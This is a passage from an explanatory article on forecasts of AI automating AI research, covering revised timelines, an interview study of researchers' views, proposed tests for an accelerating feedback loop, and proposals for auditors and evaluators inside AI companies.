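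The strength of the loop is the strengths of its three links multiplied together. Davidson puts no numbers on his changes of mind, but if the first link were twice as strong as he had believed and the other two were 20 percent stronger, the loop would be about 2.9 times as strong. Someone who had started from Naam's estimate would still conclude that the loop falls short of sustaining itself. Davidson thinks the evidence now favours accelerating progress more than it did, but that the outcome is still uncertain.

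Others changed their forecasts further. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the *AI 2027* team, had given a 50 percent chance that AI would surpass the best human researchers before 2029. Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, now all expect this in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) moved his forecast for superintelligence from most of a decade away to 2030 or sooner. Patel and Lifland's group both cite METR's report, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm it. Patel also grants, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

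### What would change their minds?

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before most of this evidence existed. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical.

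Both groups had reasons to lean the way they did. Some academics said discussing an intelligence explosion could make them look like cranks. Sceptics said companies have an incentive to exaggerate, and believers are more likely to join those companies. The sample wasn't random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so we can't infer from the numbers what AI researchers in general think.

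Field and colleagues also asked people what evidence would change their views. One professor suggested a system that could write 10,000 lines of correct code. Others wanted AI to complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, and one researcher at a nonprofit suggested looking for a tenfold boost to AI researchers. AI has since written far longer programs, OpenAI says its agents can do tasks lasting a few days, and Cotra estimates the boost at about tenfold.

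These milestones do little to separate the two sides, because Chollet can accept that AI will do impressive work and still expect the rest of the system to hold it back. A better test is whether the pace of progress at Anthropic keeps rising while its computing power and human staff grow no faster than before. If the pace rises from double the old rate to triple and then to five times, the loop is getting stronger. If it falls back towards the old rate, other parts of research are holding it back. A pace that stays at double would be harder to interpret, because progress would no longer be accelerating, but on Cotra's reasoning AI would have to supply more and more labour just to keep it there.

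Comparing companies would also help. If AI is causing the speed-up, companies that hand more of their research to AI should speed up more than others with similar growth in chips and staff. Researchers would also need measures other than tests with clear answers. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests revenue as a rough measure of how useful the models are. Revenue at leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But revenue also rises when more customers discover an existing product, and Anthropic, the fastest-growing company, makes up a larger share of the total each year.

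AI companies hold most of the data for the better tests. Chan and his co-authors want governments to place auditors inside the companies and to require reports on the pace of progress, the extent of automation and how each company divides its research spending. Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators could then check whether researchers have started waiting longer for experiments, which would be an early sign that the extra labour had stopped helping.
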